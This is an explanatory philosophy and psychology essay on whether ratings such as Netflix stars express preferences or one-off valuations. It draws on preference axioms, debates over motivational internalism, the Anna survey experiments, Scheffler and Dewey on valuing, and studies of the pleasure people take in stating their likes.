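# Do Ratings of Worth Express Preferences?

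## What is the difference between rating a thing highly and preferring it?

People rate films, restaurants, defendants in court and chatbot answers with stars or points, or by just calling them good or bad. Economists, companies and the engineers who train AI models often treat these ratings as preferences, meaning reports of what the rater would choose. On a rival view, many ratings express that the rater took the thing to be good on one occasion, which need not guide any choice.

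Suppose a viewer gives a documentary five stars out of five. Over the next year she never chooses another like it. When a friend asks what was good about the first one, she cannot say.

In March 2017 Variety reported that Netflix was about to replace its star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Users had been giving documentaries five stars and silly movies three, and then watching the silly movies more often. According to Quartz, some subscribers took the stars as a measure of quality, while Netflix wanted to know what they enjoyed. In its announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, the company explained that a thumbs-up means you like something and want similar suggestions, but this did not settle what the stars had meant.

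### Preference as a relation between two options

A preference compares two things. The entry *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", and contrasts it with notions like "good" and "desired", which evaluate one item. For example, "She prefers the documentary" is incomplete without what she prefers it to.

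Economists and logicians write X ≽ Y when a person considers X at least as good as Y. By definition, she strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. She is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y, when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold. Economists and logicians also place conditions on ≽, three of which matter for ratings.

*Completeness* requires that for any two options, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A viewer with complete preferences can rank every film against every other (ties allowed). Real people's preferences have gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts by how they might close. Some can close in only one way, which the person would find with a little reflection. Others could close in several ways, and which one is not settled beforehand. Still others never close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids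 at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The second kind is a problem for anyone who collects ratings. If the question itself prompts a person to fill the gap with whatever is on her mind, her answer expresses a constructed preference, which she may well act on afterwards but did not have before she was asked.

*Transitivity* requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The usual defence is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay a dealer to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She then has A again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

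*Invariance*, also called extensionality, requires that a preference between two options stay the same however someone describes them. "Of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through it" and "10 die" state the same fact, so a patient's ranking of surgery against radiation should not depend on which sentence the doctor used. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) observe that theorists rarely state invariance as an axiom because they assume it when they set out the options. Tversky and Kahneman consider it an essential principle of rational choice, but say that transitivity could be questioned.

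Star ratings automatically meet the first two conditions, completeness and transitivity, because any two numbers on a scale are either equal or in order, and the order of numbers is transitive. If each film has one rating, the list will look like a complete and transitive ranking even if the viewer chose the ratings at random. The scale doesn't guarantee invariance, since a person can give different ratings to the same thing under two descriptions.

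A star rating can show whether a viewer thinks a film is good or bad, which a preference ranking cannot. When someone's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can assign each option a number u so that X ≻ Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y). Economists call u an ordinal utility function. Any relabelling that keeps the order represents the preferences equally well. If 1, 2 and 3 represent someone's preferences over three films, so do 101, 102 and 900. The function therefore has no point that separates bad films from good ones. A viewer who despised all three films and a viewer who adored all three can share the same u, though their star ratings would be very different.

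Logicians have tried to define "good" in terms of preference alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts. Brogan in 1919 defined a good state of affairs as one that is better than its negation. Chisholm and Sosa in 1966 started from indifferent states, those neither better nor worse than their negations, and called a state good if it is better than some indifferent one. Under Brogan's definition, the documentary is good for this viewer if she prefers having seen it to not having seen it (or perhaps prefers that such a film exist). That is a real preference, and her five stars may well express it, but it isn't a preference about what to watch tonight.

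### Choices and mental rankings

People also disagree about what it takes to have a preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that definition, the viewer prefers comedies because those are what she plays, and her star ratings are irrelevant.

The weakness of this definition is that choices also depend on beliefs. If she passes over the documentary because she wrongly thinks the service has removed it, her choice of a comedy doesn't show how she ranks the two. People also have preferences between outcomes they can't choose. Anyone with a lottery ticket, for example, prefers winning to losing. Economists have largely not followed Samuelson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though philosophers still argue over whether economists' concept of preference is a mental one.

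The best-known account of preferences as mental states comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who holds that preferences in economics are "total subjective comparative evaluations", meaning judgments that one thing is better than another, all things considered. In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) disputes this and argues that preferences in economics need no explicit definition of that kind. Whoever is right, the distinction between total and partial preferences is useful here. A total preference reflects everything the person considers relevant, while a partial preference ranks things in only one respect, as when someone compares building designs by their looks and sets aside cost and fire safety.

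The distinction between partial and total preference gives the preference reading a good reply to the documentary case. Her stars express a partial preference, since she ranks the documentary above the comedies as a piece of film-making. On a Friday night, her total preference also depends on how tired she is and how long the film is, so she can consistently rate the documentary higher and choose a comedy. But people read ratings as preferences in order to learn what the rater would choose, and they can't learn that from a partial preference alone. They need preference in a stronger sense, which is a comparative ranking of options that disposes a person to choose one over another, given what she believes is available.

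### What a rating relates to what

An evaluative rating places one object on a scale of worth. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, describe the standard procedure in psychology, in which a participant sees one stimulus and marks how much she likes it on a fixed scale that may run from "not at all" to "very much". In the comparative procedure, she sees two stimuli and says which she likes more. Most researchers distinguish both kinds of response from the state of mind behind them. A rating is an answer, while a valuation is the state of taking something to be good or bad, whether or not a choice follows. A person can admire something without rating it, and can also fill in a rating form without admiring the object.

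Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, point out that even a person who judges an object on its own implicitly compares it with others of its kind. We call a bald eagle big and a subcompact car small, although the car is much larger. In the same way, a viewer's five stars may mean "excellent, for a documentary", which compares the film with other documentaries rather than with the other things she could watch tonight.

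Liking one documentary is also different from liking documentaries in general. *Toward an Integrative Framework for Studying Human Evaluation* separates evaluations of objects from evaluations of attributes. For example, someone can like a particular dessert without generally liking sweetness. The fact that the viewer never picks another documentary is therefore weak evidence against her preferring this one. A fairer test would offer her this film against a comedy she gave three stars, though even that is awkward because she has already seen the documentary.

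If ratings concern single objects and preferences concern pairs, there should be some way to get from one to the other. Rabinowicz (2012) proposes the most direct way in *Value Relations Revisited*, treating preference as a difference in degree between two attitudes of favouring, each directed at a single item. On this account, someone who prefers a documentary to a comedy favours the documentary more, and her preference consists only in that difference. We could then work out her preferences from honest ratings alone.

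Mulligan, in *Is preference primitive?*, examines a view of this type and finds that it fits some cases better than others. Suppose Sam is very pleased about one thing and slightly pleased about another. Perhaps that is enough for Sam to prefer the first. But Sam need not have any impression that it is *better*, and may never have compared the two. The "preference" is then a relation between two feelings rather than a separate state of mind. The account also works best if feelings differ only in degree. If Sam admires one person enormously and adores another a little, it is not obvious which of them Sam prefers. The viewer may likewise admire a documentary and enjoy a comedy, but she has to rate both on the same star scale.

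Mulligan also sketches an alternative view, in which preferring is a distinct mental episode, an impression that one thing is better or more important than another. This impression can arise without any explicit comparison, but liking each thing separately is not the same as having it. Someone who holds this view can accept that both of her ratings were sincere and still deny that together they amount to a preference.

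### Three readings of the five stars

On the *preference reading*, the viewer ranks the documentary above the films she gave fewer stars, and this ranking makes her inclined to choose it over them. This reading is the natural starting point because a single ordering accounts for both what people say and what they do, and gives definite predictions about choices nobody has yet observed.

On the *valuation reading*, she took the film to be good when it ended, and the stars express that. There may be no ranking behind them. "Spontaneous valuation" is a working label, not an established term, for a valuation made on one occasion, with no decision in view and perhaps no reasons the person can give. The nearest terms in the literature come from Kahneman and colleagues. They use "affective valuation" for the core process that determines the sign and intensity of a person's emotional response to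 an object. They use "attitude expressions" for the many responses driven mostly by that process, including smiles, charitable gifts and answers to survey questions. Neither term matches exactly. Affective valuation is emotional by definition, but someone might judge a film good with little emotion. An attitude, as psychologists measure it, is a tendency to evaluate a thing with some degree of favour or disfavour, whereas a spontaneous valuation might occur once and have no lasting effect.

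On the *no-evaluation reading*, she tapped five stars just to clear the service's rating request from the screen. Researchers call an answer from someone who has no view on the question a non-attitude. Her answer looks the same on the screen as any other five-star rating.

The readings lead to different expectations about what happens when somebody asks again, or asks differently:

| What changes | Preference | Spontaneous valuation | No evaluation |
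|---|---|---|---|
| The same question comes again later | Same answer, unless tastes or information have changed | Similar answer in a similar mood and setting; otherwise it may drift | Scatter, or a fixed habit such as always tapping the last star |
| New wording, same object | No change | Change wherever the new words bring something else to mind | No pattern, or a response to surface cues |
| A larger quantity of the same good | Higher rating, if the rater wants more of it | Little change, unless something draws attention to the quantity | No regular effect |
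| Two objects side by side | Same order as the separate ratings | The order may reverse | Order unrelated to the separate ratings |
| A later choice between them | The higher-rated one, if the rater believes both are available | Often the higher-rated one, but it need not be | No relation |

The middle column largely follows Kahneman and colleagues' list of ways attitudes differ from preferences. The outer columns follow from the definitions.

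Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people ignore quantity because they often judge a whole set by a typical member. A viewer who rates a series by the one scene that stuck with her will give it the same stars whether it has six episodes or ten. The axioms of preference don't require more to be better, and she might reasonably want a shorter series, so testing whether ratings respond to quantity works best on goods like clean lakes or prevented injuries, where hardly anyone wants less. Rankings can reverse in side-by-side comparison because people who rate things separately score each one relative to its own kind, such as a superb documentary against other documentaries and a decent comedy against other comedies. When people see the two together, they judge both by the same standard and may consider features they hadn't noticed in isolation.

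The wording, quantity and side-by-side rows best separate the readings, because preference and valuation would produce different results in those tests. Steady answers over time are evidence against random tapping, but they fit a preference and a lasting liking equally well. A later choice that agrees with the rating also fits both equally well, since people often choose what they have liked.

Even there, a defender of the preference reading has two replies. The first is that the rater has a ranking but reports it carelessly. Careless reporting should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, so this reply explains scatter better than it explains a shift in the same direction in most people. The second is that the options should be described more finely. "This documentary after a long day" and "this documentary on a free Sunday" are different options, and ranking them differently is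 not inconsistent. That is fair up to a point, but each refinement removes a prediction along with a possible counterexample. If every evening gets its own description, we can no longer use a five-star rating to predict anything the rater will do.

The table does not record that the viewer could not say what was good about the film. The axioms of preference do not require reasons, and a ranking based on whim can satisfy them, so her failure to give a reason does not show whether she has a preference or a valuation.

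Each of the three readings could be true of some ratings on the same website. Netflix had at one point collected more than 10 billion star ratings, according to Variety, and they probably didn't all come about in the same way. Tests like those in the table can show which reading fits most ratings of a given kind, collected in a given way. A result for star ratings of films may not apply to a juror's award or a verdict on a chatbot's answer.

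## Can someone sincerely judge a thing good and have no inclination to choose it?

On the valuation reading, the viewer sincerely judged the documentary good but had no inclination to choose anything like it. Some philosophers think this is impossible, at least for moral judgements. If they are right, and the same is true of judgements about films, either she didn't mean her five stars or she had some inclination that her viewing history doesn't show.

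*Motivational internalism* is the view that a sincere judgement of value necessarily brings some motivation with it. *Externalism* is the view that someone can make such a judgement without being motivated. Externalists agree that people usually want to do what they judge good, but they explain this by a further fact about those people, such as a desire to be a good person.

*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the simplest version of internalism about moral duties. Simple internalism holds that, necessarily, a person who judges that she morally ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. The judgment is a state of mind, not a statement, so someone who lies about her moral views is not a counterexample.

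Internalism owes much of its appeal to cases like this one, which *Aesthetic Judgements and Motivation* (Archer, 2013) borrows from the philosopher Michael Smith. Jane tells Jill that they both ought to give money to famine relief, but when a charity worker comes by asking for donations, Jane refuses. Internalists can readily explain why her behaviour is puzzling, since they hold that anyone who really made that judgement would feel at least some pull to give.

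Smith also argues from changes of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates his argument with Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. An internalist explains this by the nature of the judgement. According to Smith, an externalist has to say that Jones has a standing desire to do whatever is right. He calls that desire a fetish, because good people care directly about things like justice and the welfare of those they love. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, replies that a desire to be moral may first prompt someone to help a stranger, but that her wish to help can then continue without that desire. So externalists seem able to explain why Jones would stop. The expectation that behaviour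 will change with judgement is also much weaker for films. If a critic persuaded the viewer that the documentary was even better than she had thought, we would not necessarily expect her to change what she watches on Friday nights.

Internalism could support the preference reading when combined with the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If moral judgements necessarily motivate and beliefs alone never do, then moral judgements seem more like desires than beliefs. If the same were true of judgements about films, a five-star rating would express something close to a desire.

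Even then, ratings would not be preferences. The motivation that simple internalism requires can be slight, and a stronger one can outweigh it. A viewer who feels a faint pull towards documentaries and a strong pull towards comedies meets the requirement and still watches comedies every night. To infer from her ratings how she ranks her options, we would need a proportional version of internalism, on which she feels more drawn to a thing the better she judges it to be. Nick Zangwill has argued against a related claim about morality, that motivation varies with the strength of a person's moral belief. His examples are people whose motivation has weakened but not disappeared.

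### Amoralists and depressed people

The usual counterexample to simple internalism is the amoralist, a seemingly rational and strong-willed person who makes moral judgements and is indifferent to them. If such a person is possible, moral judgement doesn't necessarily bring motivation. R. M. Hare suggested that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so an amoralist who calls theft wrong means only that other people call it wrong. Raters may do something similar when they give a famous film five stars because critics admire it. Smith suggests that amoralists haven't mastered moral concepts. Björklund and colleagues report that critics have found both replies ad hoc.

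Depression is harder for internalists to explain away. A severely depressed person may still think that she ought to help a friend but feel no pull to do it, and it would be odd to say that she no longer holds her moral views. Many internalists therefore add a condition C, so that the claim becomes □((J ∧ C) → M), meaning that, necessarily, anyone who makes the judgment and meets C is motivated to act on it. They disagree over what C should be.

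Some say that C is psychological normality. They treat a moral judgement as a disposition to act that shows itself only in a normally working mind, much as sugar remains soluble while it is dry. Others, including Smith, say that C is practical rationality. They often take a moral judgement to be a belief about what one has reason to do, so a person who feels no pull towards acting on it is failing by her own standards. John McDowell and others say that C is a kind of moral perceptiveness, and that anyone who fully saw what was right would also want to do it.

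These conditions protect internalism from counterexamples, but they raise two problems. If C just means "in whatever state moral judgements motivate", the claim is trivially true. And if a judgement can occur without motivation, it may be an ordinary belief, in which case the argument that moral judgements are like desires fails.

Evidence from real patients hasn't settled the matter. In 2003 Adina Roskies argued that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, pass tests of moral thinking but seem indifferent to moral considerations. Her critics doubt both that these patients have moral beliefs and that they lack moral motivation. Michael Cholbi argues that people with depression don't show the loss of moral motivation that the philosophers' example assumes.

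Conditional internalism makes exceptions for people who are depressed or irrational, but the documentary viewer is neither. If some version of it held for films, her star rating would have to come with some inclination to choose the documentary.

### A background of judgements that do motivate

Other internalists look beyond the single judgement. Suppose two women both say that a life of service is good, though neither now cares about anyone but herself. One used to care about others and acted accordingly, so it makes sense to say that she still thinks a life of service is good and has only lost her motivation. The other has never cared about other people, and many of us would hesitate to say that she really judges such a life good.

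Björklund and colleagues call the view that such pairs suggest *deferred internalism*. It holds that, necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, then either she has some motivation to do it or some relevantly connected moral judgements come with motivation. In symbols, this is □(J → (M ∨ B)), where J stands for her making the judgement, M for her having some motivation to act on it, and B for there being connected judgements that come with motivation.

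Defenders of the view look for this background in different places. Simon Blackburn, discussing Milton's Satan, looks to other judgements by the same person, perhaps earlier ones. Jon Tresan looks to the person's community. Jamie Dreier accepts either, so an unmotivated person can make a moral judgement if she once had moral motivation, or if her judgements connect to a practice in which such judgements often motivate people.

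If we extend Blackburn's version to ratings, the viewer can judge the documentary good without feeling drawn to it, provided that other judgements of hers, say about novels or meals, do move her. But if someone awarded stars to thousands of films, books and restaurants and never felt drawn to anything she rated highly, then on this version she would be applying the word "good" without judging anything good.

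On Tresan's more lenient version, even this lifelong rater could make genuine judgements, so long as the people around her generally care about what they call good. His version rules out genuine judgements only in a whole community of people like her. Defenders of communal versions think intuitions favour internalism most strongly in that case, since we may be very reluctant to say that a community that has never cared about "right" and "wrong" makes moral judgements with those words.

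Whether the viewer meets the requirement depends on what counts as "relevantly connected". If judgements about documentaries need a background of other judgements about documentaries, she may not meet it, because she never chooses documentaries. If any evaluative judgement will do, nearly everyone meets it, and we learn nothing about a particular rating by applying it.

Tresan also argues that the background is necessary only because of how we classify beliefs. Nothing in a planet's make-up forces it to orbit a star, but we don't count a body as a planet unless it orbits one. Similarly, he argues, a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content come with motivation in the believer's community, though the belief itself can be an ordinary one that moves nobody. If this is right about films too, a person in a community of lifelong raters could be in exactly the state of mind we are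 in when we think a film good, and we would just call it something else.

Some externalists, including Svavarsdóttir, insist that they can imagine amoralists without any background of motivated judgements. Matthew Bedke replies that they tacitly assume one. *Contingent Parasites and Exotic Amoralists* (2023) defends externalism while conceding that all our unmotivated judgements depend on motivated ones. It also suggests that nobody could create a community of beings like us whose judgements were radically disconnected from their motivation. But it attributes this to the structure of the neural systems that humans happen to use to evaluate things. The dependence would then be robust but contingent, and minds built differently might not share it.

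This externalist and the deferred internalist expect much the same from ratings by actual people. Both expect some isolated judgements that don't motivate, but think people who never care about anything they praise will be rare or nonexistent. They disagree about creatures with a different psychology.

### Survey experiments on unmotivated judgement

Much of this debate rests on philosophers' reactions to imaginary people, and philosophers are divided. In a survey of 102 metaethicists by the website PhilPapers, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 externalism. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) therefore ran a series of experiments on people with less of a theory to defend.

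Shaun Nichols described to 26 undergraduates a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and 85% answered that the man really understands that it is wrong. Björnsson and colleagues later put the same question to 93 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and only 48% agreed. They also objected that Nichols's description did not rule out some slight motivation to avoid hurting others, and that participants may have credited the criminal with understanding because they wanted to blame him. Their third objection was that internalism is a claim about moral belief, and a person might grant that the criminal understands that hurting others is wrong without granting that he believes it.

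In their own scenario, a woman called Anna classifies actions as "morally right" and "morally wrong" the way everyone else does. She is buying a phone, and the cashier shows her two identical ones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. Anna thinks that not taking it would be a typical example of what she classifies as wrong, but she has no desire at all to take it and feels no guilt. Since the phones are identical, self-interest can't be masking a weak moral motive. In the main version, she is indifferent because she lacks empathy.

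Each participant answered one yes-or-no question about what Anna understands or believes. The researchers then changed the explanation for her indifference, and in one version gave her a motive that was weaker than her taste for a black phone. The table gives the share of yes answers, from groups of 33 to 88 people.

| Anna's situation | She understands it is wrong | She believes it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
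| Struggles with the choice and feels guilty later | 85% | 80% |
| Is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| Lacks empathy | 76% | 46% |
| Goes only by what other people call wrong | 51% | 45% |
| Is indifferent for no stated reason | 55% | 36% |

The listless Anna has no motivation at all, yet 70% of participants said she believes the choice is wrong. That counts against simple internalism as an account of how people ordinarily talk. It fits the conditional and deferred versions, since she is in an abnormal state and used to care. When the story didn't explain Anna's indifference, only 36% said she had this belief. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that moral judgements motivate, and make exceptions when they can see what prevented the motivation. The evidence for that pattern is incomplete, because the share of participants who attributed the belief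 did not differ significantly between the Anna who lacks empathy and the Anna whose indifference is unexplained.

The researchers also tested whether people credit wrongdoers with understanding in order to blame them. In one pair of stories, Anna tries out a rifle by shooting either a hiker or a parked motorcycle. If people did this, more of them should have said that she understood when she shot the hiker, but 58% said so for the hiker and 62% for the motorcycle.

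Björnsson and colleagues conclude that at least a substantial majority of people have an internalist understanding of moral belief. The answers about the Anna without empathy are less decisive. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 46% said that she believes the choice is wrong, and 49% of another group said that she "herself thinks" so. Replications leaned further towards internalism. In these, 34% of American students said that she believes it, and 32% of a Swedish sample said that she herself thinks it. Even so, about a third of people in the replications attributed a moral opinion to someone wholly indifferent to it.

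The researchers discount these answers by pointing to the Anna who goes only by what other people call wrong. She has no moral view of her own, yet 45% of participants said that she believes the choice is wrong, so a yes to that question may be weak evidence that participants think she holds a moral view herself. But only 20% said that this Anna *herself thinks* it wrong, compared with 49% for the Anna without empathy. Participants could evidently tell a borrowed opinion from one's own when the wording drew attention to the difference, and about half still allowed that a person could hold a moral opinion of her own and not care.

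### Operas, horror films and soup kitchens

Anna's judgements were all about what it would be wrong to do. Archer discusses a case closer to that of the documentary viewer. Alex says that Wagner's *Ring Cycle* has very high aesthetic value, but he is never motivated to go to other Wagner operas, and sees the latest Hollywood blockbuster instead. Archer finds this puzzling too, and considers a form of internalism that would explain why. On this view, a rational and aesthetically competent person who judges a work of art to be good necessarily has some motivation to seek out similar works.

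Caj Strandberg, one of the five researchers who ran the Anna experiments, doubts that internalism about judgements of art is as plausible as internalism about morality. He finds it easy to imagine a person who recognises that a work is good but has grown tired of the sensation such works give her. Tiredness would explain why Alex skips the opera, but not why Jane refuses to give to famine relief.

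Walter Sinnott-Armstrong goes further. He sees no reason why he couldn't judge a modern painting creative and have no desire at all to see it. We want to know why the tired art lover has lost interest, but his lack of desire seems to need no explanation.

A third difficulty comes from Matthew Kieran's observation that enjoying some kinds of art takes traits that a person has to cultivate. Archer imagines a horror fan who starts spending time with people who like realist cinema. She learns to appreciate its slower pace, but loses her capacity to enjoy horror as a result. She still judges horror films to have great aesthetic value, but has no wish to watch one. She is a better example of unmotivated judgement than the documentary viewer, because she knows the genre well and her five-star rating of a horror film could not be dismissed as careless.

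Archer accepts all three cases but denies that they reveal anything special about art. He argues that the critics have compared aesthetic *goodness* with moral *obligation*, and that people can just as easily judge something morally good without being motivated to do it. Someone who has helped at a soup kitchen for ten years may be too tired of it to go on, and she can still judge the work morally good without being irrational. People also often admire acts beyond the call of duty with no thought of doing them. As a moral counterpart to the creative painting, he offers the judgement that helping to clear landmines would be courageous. One can even think that suicide bombers show courage while judging their acts to be bad overall. A war hero who has spent years cultivating courage may have no inclination towards charity work that he sincerely considers good. Archer finds a lack of motivation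 puzzling in these cases only if the person thinks the act is required of them.

Archer proposes that if a rational person judges that she herself has most reason, all things considered, to do something, she must be motivated to do it. Moral requirements often coincide with judgements of that kind, but verdicts on operas seldom do, which would explain why Jane seems stranger than Alex. Archer admits that his proposal doesn't explain why Alex seems strange at all. It also does little to support reading ratings as preferences, because a viewer who gives five stars has rarely concluded that she has most reason to do anything.

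Unlike "I ought to give money", the judgement "This film is good" doesn't name an act that the person should have some motivation to do. The viewer might be inclined to seek out similar works, watch the film again, recommend it, pay for its restoration or vote to give it a prize. She might feel inclined to recommend the documentary to everyone she knows but never to watch another. An internalist who insists on one particular act will soon meet counterexamples. If he says only that the judgement must bring some inclination, he is hard to refute, but he can no longer tell us what the viewer would choose.

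Sometimes a person judges worth in a situation where they must also decide what to do. In one of Archer's examples, the judge of a competition concludes that she has most aesthetic reason to give the award to one novel over another. Her verdict is about what to do, and it comes very close to a preference in the full sense. Most people who rate a film after watching it have no such decision to make.

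### Valuing something and thinking it valuable

We can think that opera is valuable without *valuing* opera. Samuel Scheffler has an influential account of the difference, which Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, uses as a starting point. According to Scheffler, a person who values opera-going for its own sake meets four conditions:

1. She believes that it is valuable.
2. She is prone to various emotions about it, such as disappointment at a cancelled performance.
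3. She experiences those emotions as appropriate.
4. She tends to treat facts about opera as reasons when she decides what to do.

A person can believe that something is valuable without valuing it. Svavarsdóttir's example is someone who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but has no emotional or motivational investment in them. Kubala considers this a normal result of human limits and not necessarily a failure of rationality, since we can judge the value of any number of things but have a limited capacity to value them. The documentary viewer fits this description. Her judgment that the film was good is a valuation, but she doesn't value documentaries in Scheffler's sense.

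Kubala argues that people also value things they don't believe to be valuable. In one example, Rafael thinks that professional sport is a waste of time and that athletes earn too much. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the German players. He is disappointed when Germany loses the final and isn't ashamed of his disappointment. When asked whether following football is worthwhile, he still says no.

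One might object that Rafael really values the excitement of the tournament, which he does think worthwhile. Kubala suggests checking whether he keeps watching once the tournament is over, and adds that his emotions are about the matches and their results. Another objection is that Rafael must implicitly believe that football is valuable. But the only evidence for such a belief would be the emotions and habits it is supposed to explain.

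A person can also value a trashy television show without judging it good. She may look forward to it every week and be sad if the network cancels it, yet refuse to call it good and be unable to name anything valuable about it. Some of the Netflix subscribers who gave silly movies three stars and kept watching them may have been like this. Such people tend to choose a show because they value it, but they rate it by what they think it is worth. Their choices therefore don't show that ratings express preferences, though a defender of the preference reading might welcome the example.

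Rossi and Tappolet hold that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it, rather than a desire, a belief, a single attitude of caring or some mixture of these. They think there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. If so, a single star scale will lump different ways of valuing together. Philosophers often understand sentiments as standing dispositions to feel various emotions and moods. If sentiments are such dispositions, a burst of admiration as a film ends may be a sign that the viewer values the film, but it is not itself valuing.

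*Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) distinguishes two accounts of valuing that philosophers hold. On the surface account, valuing something means having enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On the layer account, it means having a mental state that represents the thing as valuable, and the dispositions are only that state's usual effects.

They illustrate the difference with Barak, who is a devoted partner to Abby for years and then becomes severely depressed. He no longer tries to resolve tensions or responds to the ups and downs of her life, and he gives her needs no special weight. Yet he sincerely says that he still values their relationship. On the surface account, he no longer values it, because nearly all the dispositions are gone. A defender of the layer account can take his word as evidence that the underlying state is still there.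 Scheffler's own view is compatible with either verdict, since he says that valuing "involves" his four conditions without saying which of them it consists in.

Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts, and think the choice depends partly on what we want to use the concept for. The surface account suits someone who wants to predict how a person will behave, as companies that collect ratings usually do. But it makes valuing something on a single occasion almost impossible, because the viewer would have had to acquire a set of dispositions when the film ended and lose them by the next evening. Scheffler's conditions are nearly as hard to meet in one evening, although the belief that the film is valuable could come and go that quickly.

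The layer account allows a one-off valuation, because its definition doesn't require the mental state to last or to affect later choices. John Dewey would still have objected, since he thought valuation requires a problem to solve. If Smith is right that valuing something is just believing it valuable, the viewer valued the documentary for as long as she believed it was good. David Lewis held that valuing something is desiring to desire it. By that standard, she might value documentaries even now, if she wishes she wanted to watch them.

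## Do people evaluate things when there is nothing to decide?

Dewey's objection, in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), was that "valuation takes place only when there is something the matter." He thought a person makes a valuation when she has a trouble to end, a lack to make good or a conflict among her own tendencies to resolve. She forms an "end-in-view", an idea of a result that would fix the problem if she acted on it. Forming that idea takes inquiry, so Dewey held that every valuation is partly intellectual. On his account, the documentary viewer did not make a valuation, because she had no problem to solve and no plans to act when the film ended.

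Dewey didn't deny that she could have enjoyed or admired the film. As Eames (1961) explains in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, he had a separate word, "valuing", for prizing, cherishing or relishing a thing. Prizing starts as "a dumb, formless experience of a thing as a good", and it can happen without a problem or any thought. It would count as a valuation in the broader sense of taking something to be good. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what such an experience is worth. For Dewey, an enjoyment that nobody has thought about is only a "problematic good". It becomes a value once someone has examined its causes and consequences. He would have considered a catalogue of things people have enjoyed to be sociology, and presumably ten billion star ratings too.

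Eames doubts that Dewey could keep prizing and evaluation apart. Dewey says in one place that enjoying a good passes "insensibly and inevitably" into appraising it, but elsewhere he describes inquiry as starting from a felt difficulty. In a 1949 footnote, he admitted that some of his earlier writings had separated the two too sharply, and said that they were phases of one development. Eames thinks Dewey faces a problem either way. If prizing and evaluation differ in kind, Dewey has to explain how a considered judgement of value relates to the enjoyment that came before it. If they differ only in degree, he risks turning all evaluation into immediate feeling or all experience into thought. The 1949 footnote also makes the 1939 sentence harder to defend, since a person enjoying a film may already have begun to evaluate it even though nothing is wrong.

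If Dewey's sentence is defended by counting even a request for a star rating as a small trouble, which tapping a star solves, then every question creates a trouble and no answer to a question could be evidence against it. A similar but more testable claim is that people judge things good or bad only when they have a decision to make. That claim would be false if people readily evaluate things on request with no decision in view, and more clearly false if they also do so when nobody has asked.

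### The pleasure of saying what one likes

Consumer researchers long assumed that people judge products in order to decide what to buy. He, Melumad and Pham challenged this assumption in *The Pleasure of Assessing and Expressing Our Likes and Dislikes* (2019). In a typical experiment, one group of participants said how much they liked each of several T-shirts, while another group judged the same T-shirts on a neutral attribute, such as how colourful or casual they were. Neither group had to choose or buy anything. The first group rated the task as more fun on a seven-point scale. According to *Evaluation Therapy* (2023), a Columbia Business School press release about the research, participants also got more pleasure from their likes and dislikes when they could express them than when they kept them private.

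The paper describes seven experiments, most with about 500 people in each group. The press release lists eight experiments and seven replications, with more than 7,900 participants in all. It also says that people who judged their likes rated the task five or higher, while the others rated it four or lower, which suggests a gap of at least a point. The published effect sizes suggest a smaller gap, roughly 0.2 to 0.7 points. This estimate assumes that answers varied about as much as they did in later replications, and it is based on the share of the variation in enjoyment explained by the kind of judgement people made, which ranged from 0.6% to 6.9% across the published experiments.

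Wittich, Landwehr and Wentzel (2021), in *I Like, Therefore I Am!*, repeated the T-shirt comparison with 202 students at a German university. Students who rated their liking gave the task an average of 4.52 for enjoyment, against 3.69 for those who rated casualness. Among 1,046 workers on Mechanical Turk, the averages were 5.59 and 5.51, too close to show a difference. The researchers suspect that people who fill in surveys all the time stop noticing the pleasure of rating what they like. If so, the pleasure may also fade for anyone who rates things as a job.

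He and colleagues think evaluation is pleasant because it lets people express who they are. They ruled out the alternative explanation that judging one's likes is simply easier than judging casualness. But Wittich and colleagues point out that this test had only about 60 people per group and a 33% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. In their own second experiment, 599 people rated both T-shirts and laundry detergents. They enjoyed rating the T-shirts more, partly because they felt they were expressing more about themselves and partly because the task felt easier. Self-expression contributed about seven times as much as ease.

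A defender of the preference reading can reply that people who evaluate things may be preparing for later choices, even if they have none in mind. Someone who works out today which T-shirts she likes will shop faster next month. This reasonably explains why evaluating is pleasant, but not why stating the opinion adds to the pleasure, because a private opinion would be just as useful in the shop.

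Self-expression also causes some difficulty for the valuation reading. If people enjoy rating things as a way of telling others about themselves, the viewer may have given five stars partly to show that she appreciates documentaries. She could sincerely think the film is good and still have rounded up for that reason.

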